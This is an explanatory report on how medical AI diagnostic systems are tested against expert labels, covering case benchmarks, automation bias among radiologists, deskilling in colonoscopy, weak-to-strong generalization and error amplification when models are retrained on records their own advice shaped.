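The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes accounts of puzzling cases with their eventual diagnoses, and researchers have tested diagnostic software on them since the 1950s. Brodeur and colleagues gave 143 of these cases to o1-preview, an earlier version of o1. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the published one in 78% of cases and put it first in 52%. The model may have read some of these cases in training, but it did not do significantly worse on those published after its training data ended (74%, against 80% for older cases).

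*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turned 304 of the journal's cases into an interactive test. The contestant, a doctor or an AI system, starts with two or three sentences about the patient and must ask questions and order tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file reveals a finding only in reply to a specific request. If the contestant orders a test that the published case does not mention, the model makes up a plausible result.

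A second language model, OpenAI's o3, grades each answer by comparing it with the published diagnosis, using a rubric that physicians wrote. It accepts the answer if the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. As a check, Microsoft's own physicians marked 112 of the answers. They disagreed with o3 on five, and thought it had been too strict on four of those. The grader only has to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same illness, which is much easier than diagnosing the patient, so having one AI system grade another is less circular here than it sounds.

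Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator has a language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading theory and another who looks for cheaper tests. *Science* published the results on 22 October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) that the system solved 83% of the cases, compared with 36% for the physicians.

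The size of the advantage depends on what the physicians were allowed to do. For the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues told 21 physicians not to use search engines, language models or other online sources, mainly because the answers were online. The physicians solved 20% of the cases they attempted, while the system solved at least 80% in its stronger configurations. In the 2026 comparison, the physicians could look things up, and the advantage fell from about fourfold to a little over twofold, although Microsoft had also moved to newer models by then.

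The physicians in both versions were generalists, but specialists or whole teams would normally handle patients like these. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could expect a single doctor to master such a range of cases, and ask whether a hospital team would be a fairer comparison. The 21 physicians also spent only about 12 minutes on each case.

Much of the improvement came from the underlying language models, and IT之家 reports the same about the 2026 results. In 2025, o3 solved 79% of the cases with a simple prompt and 82% within the orchestrator. The orchestrator had a larger effect on the estimated cost of each diagnosis, which fell from $7,850 to $4,735.

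### Scores for treatment and reasoning

Treatment decisions often can't be checked against a confirmed answer in the way a diagnosis can. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians on decisions with "no clear right answers". Experts wrote the marking schemes through a Delphi process, in which a panel gives opinions over several rounds to work towards agreement. Brodeur and colleagues later gave the trial's five cases to o1-preview, which reached a median score of 89%. Physicians had scored 34% with their usual references and 41% with GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone had scored 42%.

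With a score of 89%, o1-preview came much closer to the experts' collective view than individual physicians did. This is good evidence that it was better than a typical physician working alone on these five cases. But the score cannot show that the model was better than the panel, because a treatment plan better than any the panel had thought of would earn no extra points.

In these figures, physicians with GPT-4 scored almost the same as GPT-4 alone, which Xing saw as a warning that they might be deferring to it unconsciously. Matching averages are weak evidence of this, since two groups can reach the same score with different answers. In the diagnostic trial by Goh and colleagues, the physicians clearly did not adopt everything the model wrote, or they would have scored closer to the model's 92%.

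Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with experienced physicians on 20 teaching cases. The model received a perfect score for how it documented its reasoning in 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for the physicians. But it was not significantly better than the physicians at including the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss in its initial list.

The table shows how much each comparison depended on expert opinion.

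| Comparison | Source of the right answer | Who marked the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients, Brodeur and colleagues | The patient's full record, including follow-up visits | Two physicians |
| Published cases, Brodeur and colleagues | The diagnosis published with the case | Two physicians |
| Published cases, Nori and colleagues | The diagnosis published with the case | A language model with a physicians' rubric |
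| Six written cases, Goh and colleagues and Everett and colleagues | A preset final diagnosis for 2 of 19 points, and the graders' opinion for 17 | Two physicians |
| Five treatment cases, Brodeur and colleagues | A marking scheme agreed by experts | Two physicians |

The scores in the last two rows depend heavily on the same kind of judgement that the AI system is supposed to have surpassed. They can still be informative, because experts with time, sample answers and a colleague to consult can often recognise a good answer that they would not have produced themselves. But this works less well as models improve, because graders are likely to mark down an unusual recommendation if none of them knows the sound reason for it.

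Legal work would usually have to be graded this way, as Recchia and colleagues' contract-law questions were, because most contract clauses never reach a court that could show whether they were prudent.

### What cases with known answers leave out

Tests built from confirmed diagnoses include only cases that doctors eventually solved. They can show that an AI system reaches the diagnosis sooner than a doctor, or with less information, but not that it finds diseases the whole profession overlooks, because those patients have the wrong diagnosis in their records or none. The tests also exclude patients whose illness was never explained, although an uncertain doctor might want help with them most.

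The journal cases Microsoft used include no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 people with a common symptom has a certain rare disease, and a system always detects it but also wrongly diagnoses it in 5% of the others. The system would score 100% on a test that contains only people with the disease. In a clinic, it would produce about 50 false alarms for every correct diagnosis, and each false alarm could lead to further tests or an unnecessary biopsy.

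The Boston patients were closer to ordinary practice, since the researchers picked them at random. But they picked only from people admitted to general medicine or intensive care, so the sample could not include someone the emergency department had sent home with a missed heart attack. Goh and colleagues chose their six cases more deliberately, avoiding very rare cases and simple ones with few plausible diagnoses. They also rewrote some telltale phrases in plain language.

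Someone also has to collect the information and write it down before a text-based system can use it. In the six written cases, clinicians had already decided which details to include. The emergency records were messier, but Adam Rodman, a senior author on the *Science* paper, told NPR that the model would probably have done worse with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

Microsoft has partly answered the complaint about rare diseases by testing its system on a set of common emergency department cases, where it was 1.7 times as accurate as doctors, according to IT之家. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) puts its score on these cases at 80%. A correct diagnosis may come too late to help or may not change the treatment, and EconoTimes notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. It also reports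 that Microsoft is planning a study in a hospital.

### Whether doctors would make a better system worse

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI may soon outperform doctors, including those who use AI, at five cognitive tasks: taking a patient's history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

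Emanuel and colleagues rely mainly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with an AI system improved the results when the people were better than the system, but made them worse when the system was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies likewise found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone. Emanuel and colleagues think doctors distrust algorithms even when they know the algorithms are more accurate, and may lose skill as they rely on AI.

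Whether a doctor improves on the system's accuracy depends on which answers they override. In the earlier example, where the system is right 95% of the time and the doctor 90%, the two disagree in about 14 of every 100 cases, and the system is usually right when they do. A doctor who overrides it in a random half of those disagreements corrects about two errors and introduces nearly five, so accuracy falls to about 92.5%. To improve on the system, the doctor has to be right in more than half of the cases where they override it. That is possible if they have useful information the system lacks, such as how ill the patient looks, or if they can recognise the kinds of cases it gets wrong.

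The trial by Everett and colleagues supports part of this argument. With a better way of working, clinicians came within a few points of GPT-4 alone, so involving humans does not have to lower performance much. But the clinicians did not surpass GPT-4, and surpassing it is the usual reason for keeping a doctor involved.

The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians both hold that AI should support doctors, not replace them. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary for clinicians, notes that nearly all the evidence comes from written cases and simulated tasks, and that systems often fail when they have to exchange information with real users. Emanuel and colleagues dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. epocrates points out that the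 models behind the Emanuel team's own evidence are outdated too. This objection barely weakens a forecast, however, because the newer models are more capable.

Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that a few recent studies found doctors matching or beating AI, for example on cases with atypical features. They also make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians and the two work best together.

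*LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (epocrates, 2026) reports that 21 language models did relatively well at final diagnosis but consistently struggled with one of the five tasks, producing a good list of possible diagnoses. In the Boston records, however, o1's lists were its strength. The studies used different cases, so performance on this task may depend a good deal on how it is tested.

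Physicians' opinions also determined many of the scores that Emanuel and colleagues cite. In 159 simulated consultations, for instance, physicians rated Google's AMIE system favourably for eliciting the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the doctors it competed against. Emanuel and colleagues also compare medicine with chess, where computers playing alone had overtaken teams of people and computers by 2017, but the rules of chess, like those of Go, determine who has won.

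A 2023 trial of insulin dosing measured progress in real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI system reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those receiving standard care, in which physicians adjusted the dose. In breast screening trials, researchers can likewise count cancers instead of asking doctors to rate the AI's answers.

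## What weaker or deferential experts do to a label

A hospital that wants to check its AI system seldom has a biopsy or a complete later record for every case, so it usually relies on what its own doctors wrote. A good system will look worse than it is if those doctors are less accurate than the system, and almost any system will look excellent if they have adopted its answers.

### Testing a model against a weaker expert

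Suppose that every case has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. The model is right in a share *a* of cases and the expert in a share *h*. The expert's answer is the label, so the model scores a point whenever the two agree. They agree if both are right, and also if both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. If their errors are unrelated, the model's score is

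measured accuracy = *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)

If an expert is right 85% of the time, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 81.5% against that expert's labels. Cases where both are right contribute 80.75 points, and cases where both are wrong and the model's mistake counts as correct contribute 0.75. A model that is right 80% of the time scores 71%. Even a perfect model scores only 85%, because it is marked wrong every time the expert makes a mistake.

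The better model still scores higher, but the gap has shrunk from 15 points to 10.5. The formula multiplies any true gap by 2*h* − 1, which is 0.7 for this expert. As *h* approaches 50%, the multiplier approaches zero and every model's score approaches 50%.

The test treats the expert as infallible, so a score of 81.5% may make the model look worse than the expert. But a second expert of the same skill would score only 74.5%. Model and expert disagree in 18.5 of every 100 cases, all of which the test counts as the model's errors, though the expert is the one who is wrong in about 14 of them.

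These figures assume that the expert misreads healthy and diseased scans equally often. If not, average accuracy can hide a serious problem. Suppose 10% of patients have a tumour, and the expert misses half of the tumours but never raises a false alarm. The expert is still right in 95% of cases. A model that read every scan correctly would also score 95% against the expert's labels, but half of its correct detections would count as false alarms. The figures also differ for questions with many possible answers, because the model and the expert can give different wrong answers, so the model gains fewer points from the expert's mistakes.

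### When the model and the expert make the same mistakes

The most fragile assumption is that the errors are unrelated. A faint tumour is hard for everyone to see, and a model that learned from radiologists may have learned their blind spots. If *c* is the share of cases in which model and expert are both wrong, then

measured accuracy = *a* + *h* − 1 + 2*c*

For the 95% model and the 85% expert, this gives a score of 80% if they are never wrong together and 90% if the expert shares all of the model's errors. A less accurate model can also outscore a more accurate one by sharing more of the expert's errors. If the 80% model shares ten of the expert's 15 errors in every 100 cases, it scores 85%, while the 95% model scores 81.5% if its errors are unrelated to the expert's.

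Something like this may have happened at Amazon. *Scalable Oversight in AI* (Piskala, 2024) gives a first-hand account of working on speech recognition for the company's voice assistant, Alexa, between 2019 and 2024. Developers grade such systems by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a human transcript. Over those years the rate fell from around 15% to below 3% on the test sets the team cared about. But around 2022 the scores became erratic, and some got worse after major upgrades, though the team could find nothing wrong with the upgrades. When they examined cases where the machine and the transcriber disagreed, they realised the human transcripts were no longer reliable, because the transcribers made errors about as often as the best model in use, and sometimes more often.

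Random mistakes by transcribers would lower every model's score but would not, on average, rank a worse model above a better one. They could still make the scores erratic once the models were nearly equal. A consistent fall after an upgrade would suggest that the old model and the transcribers made the same mistakes. If both wrote an ordinary word in place of an unfamiliar singer's name, a new model that got the name right would lose a point. This explanation fits Piskala's remark that the models had learned to recognise names and other entities that even expert listeners would struggle with. The account is one engineer's recollection, but it shows that developers can discover the problem by noticing that the scores make no sense and going back to the recordings. A radiology department can reread its scans in the same way, but only if its readers are good enough to settle the disagreements.

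### Testing a model when experts defer to it

Now suppose that the experts see the model's answer and adopt it in a share *d* of cases, and judge for themselves in the rest. Wherever they adopt the answer, the model automatically scores a point. Its score becomes

measured accuracy = *d* + (1 − *d*)[*ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)]

The table shows the results for experts who are right 85% of the time when they judge for themselves.

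| True accuracy of the model | Score if experts never defer | Score if experts defer in 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 97% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 96.3% |
| 80% | 71% | 94.2% |
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 90% |

With this much deference, even a model that chose answers by coin flip would score 90%. The 95% model and the 80% model both look excellent, and the gap between their scores shrinks from 10.5 points to 2.1. To have an 80% chance of telling these two models apart at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 250 cases per model with the independent experts and about 1,600 with the deferring ones.

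With the 95%-accurate model, deference raises the accuracy of the experts' labels from 85% to 93%. But the model makes 5 errors per 100 cases, and deferential experts contradict it on fewer than one of them, while independent experts contradict it on 4.25.

The table assumes that experts defer to the same model that the developer is testing. Old records instead contain answers from whichever system the hospital was using at the time. Suppose the hospital used the 80% model and its doctors adopted the model's answers in 80% of cases. If a developer now tests the 95% model on those records, and its errors are unrelated to those of the old model and the doctors, it scores 77.9%. The old model scores 94.2% on the same records, so a hospital that relied on this comparison would keep the worse system.

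The formula also treats deference as random, as if experts adopted 80% of the model's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A careful expert might accept most of the right answers and reject most of the wrong ones. A test depends on how much more often the experts give the model's answer when it is right than when it is wrong. For the independent expert, these rates are 85% and 15%, a difference of 70 points. For experts who defer at random in 80% of cases, they are 97% and 83%, a difference of 14 points. Researchers can estimate these rates by giving professionals advice that the researchers know to be wrong.

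### How often professionals accept wrong advice

Radiologists grade mammograms, or breast X-rays, on a scale of suspicion called BI-RADS. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct in 19.8% of cases, moderately experienced ones in 24.8% and very experienced ones in 45.5%.

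These figures probably overstate the effect of the advice. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged they had not compared these results with readings done without AI, so the 12 mammograms may have been harder to grade. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. The AI was also wrong in almost a third of the later cases. People might trust a more accurate system more, so the effect in a clinic could be smaller or larger.

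Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, made the missing comparison using a real product. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then again six weeks later with AI. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers caught a median of 71% of these cancers when reading alone and 39% when reading with the AI. Their agreement with the AI's wrong all-clear therefore rose from 29% before they saw it to 61% afterwards, which corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.45 in the formula.

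The AI's false alarms had no such effect. The set also included 14 healthy women in whom the AI had marked something suspicious, and the readers correctly cleared 21% of them when reading alone and 39% with the AI. The system displayed any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a low score may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the AI displayed three marks scoring between 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when reading alone, but only two did with the AI. Without the AI, the readers wrongly flagged about 79% of the women whom the AI wrongly flagged, which suggests that they and the AI make some of the same mistakes.

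Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers looked at slightly fewer points per second on the missed cancers when they had the AI (0.44 compared with 0.47), a small change compared with the fall in sensitivity. The readers always used the AI in the second round, so the order may have affected the results, and almost half of the cases contained an AI error, far more than in ordinary screening. But the AI misled readers where a wrong label is hardest to correct, since a missed cancer usually takes far longer to discover than a false alarm.

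Following the AI can still be sensible on average. A week after publishing that study, the journal *Radiology* published another in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane (2026) argues that both results are real, and that the difference depends on who reads the images alongside the algorithm.

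The form of the advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks et al., 2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how often the radiologists gave GPT-4's first diagnosis as their own, with ranges because GPT-4's explanation was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

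| Form of advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

When GPT-4 showed step-by-step reasoning, the radiologists followed its right answers about 60 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, so their answers would still work fairly well as a test of the model. When it gave a list of five diagnoses, the difference was much smaller. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list gives an illusion of completeness, so readers stop looking for a diagnosis that is not on it. It is too early to conclude that showing the reasoning solves the problem, because GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the form, and the wrong cases differed between forms. When the researchers compared only the cases where GPT-4 was right in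 every form or wrong in every form, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage in accuracy.

The effects were smaller when people answered before they saw the AI's feedback. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, compared participants' accuracy before any feedback and after all of it. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or by 9.6 among students. The study used different images and participants from the mammography experiments, so answering first is only one possible reason for the smaller effects. Answers given before the feedback can also be saved as independent labels.

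Warnings and training do not seem to be enough to protect experts from bad AI advice. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Physicians who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free advice. People may also be poor judges of when the AI has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students improved on average when they used AI, but 26 of them got worse. The students who improved and those who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. A hospital therefore couldn't find the contaminated labels just by asking its doctors which advice had helped them.

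Experts sometimes defer to an AI in their recommendation without changing their diagnosis. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee radiologists sometimes received wrong AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they had chosen the correct BI-RADS category, they changed their recommendation for the patient to match the AI's estimate. The opposite combination, a wrong category with a correct recommendation, occurred in 4.3% of evaluations. A developer who took labels from the written category would miss this influence, which can determine whether the patient gets a biopsy and therefore whether a better label ever exists.

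### Whether experts lose their skill

An expert who defers to the AI may still be able to read a scan alone. If that skill fades, even labels made without AI get worse. If *h* fell from 85% to 75%, for example, the multiplier 2*h* − 1 would drop from 0.7 to 0.5.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

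The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The 6-point fall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. They cite an earlier experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI.

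But the researchers did not assign doctors to use AI or avoid it, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients from the waiting list. The four centres did 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The patients in the second period may have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture, and the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The decline also varied between centres and doctors. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, saw it fall by 12.1 points, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The rate fell by 2.9 points among the 14 male doctors, which could have been chance, and by 15.1 points among the five female doctors.

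The paper also reports that the doctors' detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% they had achieved before AI was introduced. If AI helped at all, as randomised trials suggest, the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that some trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group had already become worse. They point out that a trial carried out in the second period would have shown an improvement from 22.4% without AI to 25.3% with it. The data are not enough to tell which reading is correct. If Budzyń and colleagues are right, the loss of skill has damaged both the labels and the human baseline that developers use to show that AI is better.

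Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called the change "skill reallocation". They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. In their view, this is harmful only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or misleading. That is a reasonable position on patient care, but it is less reassuring for labels, because the skill doctors practise less is the one developers need to test the tool. Three of the original researchers replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needed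 rigorous trials.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start.

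The two studies, both of which Yuichi Mori worked on, do not directly contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. The Norwegian study's confidence interval for the experienced doctors is also compatible with a fall of about five points. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. That group's last-phase examinations also came, on average, about 17 months after those in the first phase, and the experience gained in between could have hidden a loss.

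If the effect is temporary, a hospital could get good labels again by having some doctors work without AI for a while. Unaided readings from doctors who use AI on most other days would be worse labels, although they look just as independent in the records.

The evidence on people who learn with AI from the beginning is even thinner. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better on quality measures, but it studied only six doctors, too few to show what happens to a profession after twenty years. In another letter on the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worried that trainees might learn to look for the AI's markings instead of for polyps.

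### Why training differs from testing

A model trained on flawed labels can become more accurate than the teacher who supplied them. A single network has to fit thousands of cases at once, so random errors in the labels for similar cases largely cancel out. This doesn't happen in a test, where each case is scored separately and an accurate model loses a point for every wrong label.

Suppose an expert labels 1,000 very similar scans that all show a tumour, but misses 150 of them at random through tiredness. A network trained on these labels minimises its loss on the scans by outputting 0.85, the share labelled positive. If any output above 0.5 counts as a tumour, the network classifies all 1,000 scans correctly. It is then more accurate than the expert, but scores only 85% when tested against the expert's labels.

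Now suppose the expert is alert but always misses tumours behind the heart, where 150 of the 1,000 are. The network can detect where each tumour is, so it learns to ignore these and report the rest. It is now right in only 85% of cases, but it scores 100% on the expert's labels. Both experts were right equally often, but the pattern of their errors determined what the network learned and whether the test revealed it.

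Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, tested how far a strong model can exceed a weak teacher. They used a small language model as the teacher in place of a human. First they trained the small model on correct answers. They then had it label new examples, with all its mistakes, and trained a much larger model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find its ceiling. The result is the share of the gap that the student closes:

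performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that only copied its teacher would also be right 60% of the time and would recover none of the gap.

In almost all of the experiments, the students outperformed their teachers. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the weakest teachers, but could recover more than 40% when the teacher was only slightly weaker than the student. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Reinforcement learning from human feedback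 depends on this kind of prediction, so this is the task that most resembles real supervision of language models.

Burns and colleagues attribute the successes to what the large model had already learned in its general training, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task to perform, not teach the subject. The researchers therefore added a loss term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own answers, even where they contradict the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the share recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did not help on every task, and it slightly reduced performance for smaller students.

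The students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some of the teachers' errors. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every training example once, because it had begun to fit the teacher's errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. But with unlimited data, a student that simply fitted its labels would imitate its teacher perfectly.

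Models may surpass human teachers less easily than they surpassed these small models. Burns and colleagues expect future models to have detailed knowledge of how people behave, which would make human errors easier to imitate. The large models were also trained on a great deal of human writing about tasks that people do well, so knowledge that no one has written down could be harder to bring out with weak labels.

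Later theoretical work supports the same caution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's errors and finds that the main limits come from the teacher and the training objective. The teacher has to be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, meaning answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Training also has to stop before the student fits the teacher's errors. For models that output probabilities, the paper proves that under certain assumptions the student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree, so a student that always agrees with its teacher has no guaranteed advantage.

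The right moment to stop training is hard to find without correct answers. In the language experiments, stopping when the student best matched the correct answers recovered about 10 percentage points more of the gap than stopping when it best matched the weak labels. Burns and colleagues could measure this difference because they had the correct answers, but they note that nobody will have them for tasks that people cannot evaluate. A hospital whose doctors are weaker than its AI might train a system that avoids their mistakes, but if it scored the system against their labels, each avoided mistake would count as an error.

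## Retraining on decisions that AI has influenced

A model trained on old hospital records becomes less accurate as treatments, patients and definitions of disease change. Developers usually respond by retraining it on newer records, as Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* notes. But if doctors have been using the model, the newer records also reflect its advice. A radiologist who defers to the model may have written down its answer. In intensive care, the model's advice can even affect whether a patient lives, so even a recorded death is no longer a label independent of the model.

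### How a false alarm becomes a label

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) use the term *error amplification* for what happens when a model's mistakes become labels and the model learns them again at the next update. Their main example is a model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will die. Suppose it predicts death for someone who would have recovered. Doctors who believe the prediction may switch to palliative care, which aims at comfort rather than cure, and the patient may die as a result. The death is then recorded, and the mistaken prediction counts as correct.

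Let *y* be 1 if the patient would die even with full treatment and 0 if the patient would survive. The label in the record, ŷ, follows this rule:

- ŷ = 1 if *y* = 1
- ŷ = 1 with probability *p* if *y* = 0 and the model predicted death
- ŷ = 0 in all other cases

The probability *p* is the chance that the doctors act on the wrong prediction and that acting on it causes the death. Adam and colleagues set *p* to 1 in most of their experiments, as if the model made the decisions by itself. They also assume that only false alarms can change a label. If the model wrongly expects a patient to survive, the patient receives full treatment and dies anyway, so the record is correct.

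In other settings, the main harm comes from missed cases. If a model misses a cancer and the radiologist agrees with it, the scan is recorded as healthy. The same analysis applies, with the two kinds of error swapped. The mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues suggests that *p* could exceed one half when the label comes from an expert's opinion.

The retraining step is

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of *L*(ŷ, *f*(*x*; θ)) over the records *D*(θₜ)

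Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *f*(*x*; θ) is the probability of death it gives for a patient with characteristics *x*, and *L* is the loss. *D*(θₜ) is the set of records the hospital collected while using version *t* of the model. Retraining therefore fits the new version to labels that the old version helped produce.

The equation comes from research by Perdomo and colleagues on *performative prediction*, meaning predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. Such predictions also occur outside medicine. Adam and colleagues cite a proof that if a city assigns police officers only in proportion to the crime that officers discover, a district with slightly more crime than the others eventually gets all the officers.

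### A small cohort through two updates

An invented example shows how the errors spread. A hospital admits 400 patients a year, 100 at each of four levels of severity. With full treatment, 20 would die at level 1, 30 at level 2, 40 at level 3 and 70 at level 4. The model estimates the risk at each level by averaging that level's death rate with those of the neighbouring levels, a crude version of how real models generalise between similar patients. It predicts death if its estimate is 50% or more, and *p* is 1.

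The first version learned from clean records. It estimates a death rate of (30 + 40 + 70)/3, or about 47%, for level 3 and (40 + 70)/2, or 55%, for level 4, so it predicts death only at level 4. All 100 patients at level 4 receive palliative care and die, including 30 who would have survived.

The hospital then retrains the model on that year's records. The death rate at level 4 is now 100%, which raises the estimate for level 3 to (30 + 40 + 100)/3, or about 57%. In the second year, the model predicts death at level 3 as well, and another 60 patients who would have survived die. At the second retraining, the estimate for level 2 rises to (20 + 30 + 100)/3, or exactly 50%, and the model predicts death there too.

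| | First version | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels at which it predicts death | 4 | 3 and 4 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| False alarms among the 240 patients who would survive | 30 (12.5%) | 90 (37.5%) | 160 (66.7%) |
| Accuracy against the recorded labels | 77.5% | 87.5% | 95% |
| Accuracy against what full treatment would have achieved | 70% | 65% | 55% |

The hospital can see only the third row, which suggests the model is improving. To fill in the fourth row, it would need to know what would have happened to some patients if the doctors had not stopped their treatment.

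Either of two changes would stop the errors from reaching level 2. If *p* were 0.5, half of the false alarms would leave a living patient in the records, and the estimate for level 2 would be only 40% after the second update. If *p* stayed at 1 but the hospital kept the original clean records and retrained on them along with the new ones, the estimate would be about 37%.

### What the intensive-care simulations found

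Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) had already simulated this process in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, using the records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays in Boston between 1996 and 2019. About 10% of the patients had died. The team trained models on the earliest years, then moved forward a year at a time. At each step they changed the labels of some false alarms from "survived" to "died", retrained the model and reset its threshold. The share of false alarms they relabelled represented how far clinicians trusted the model.

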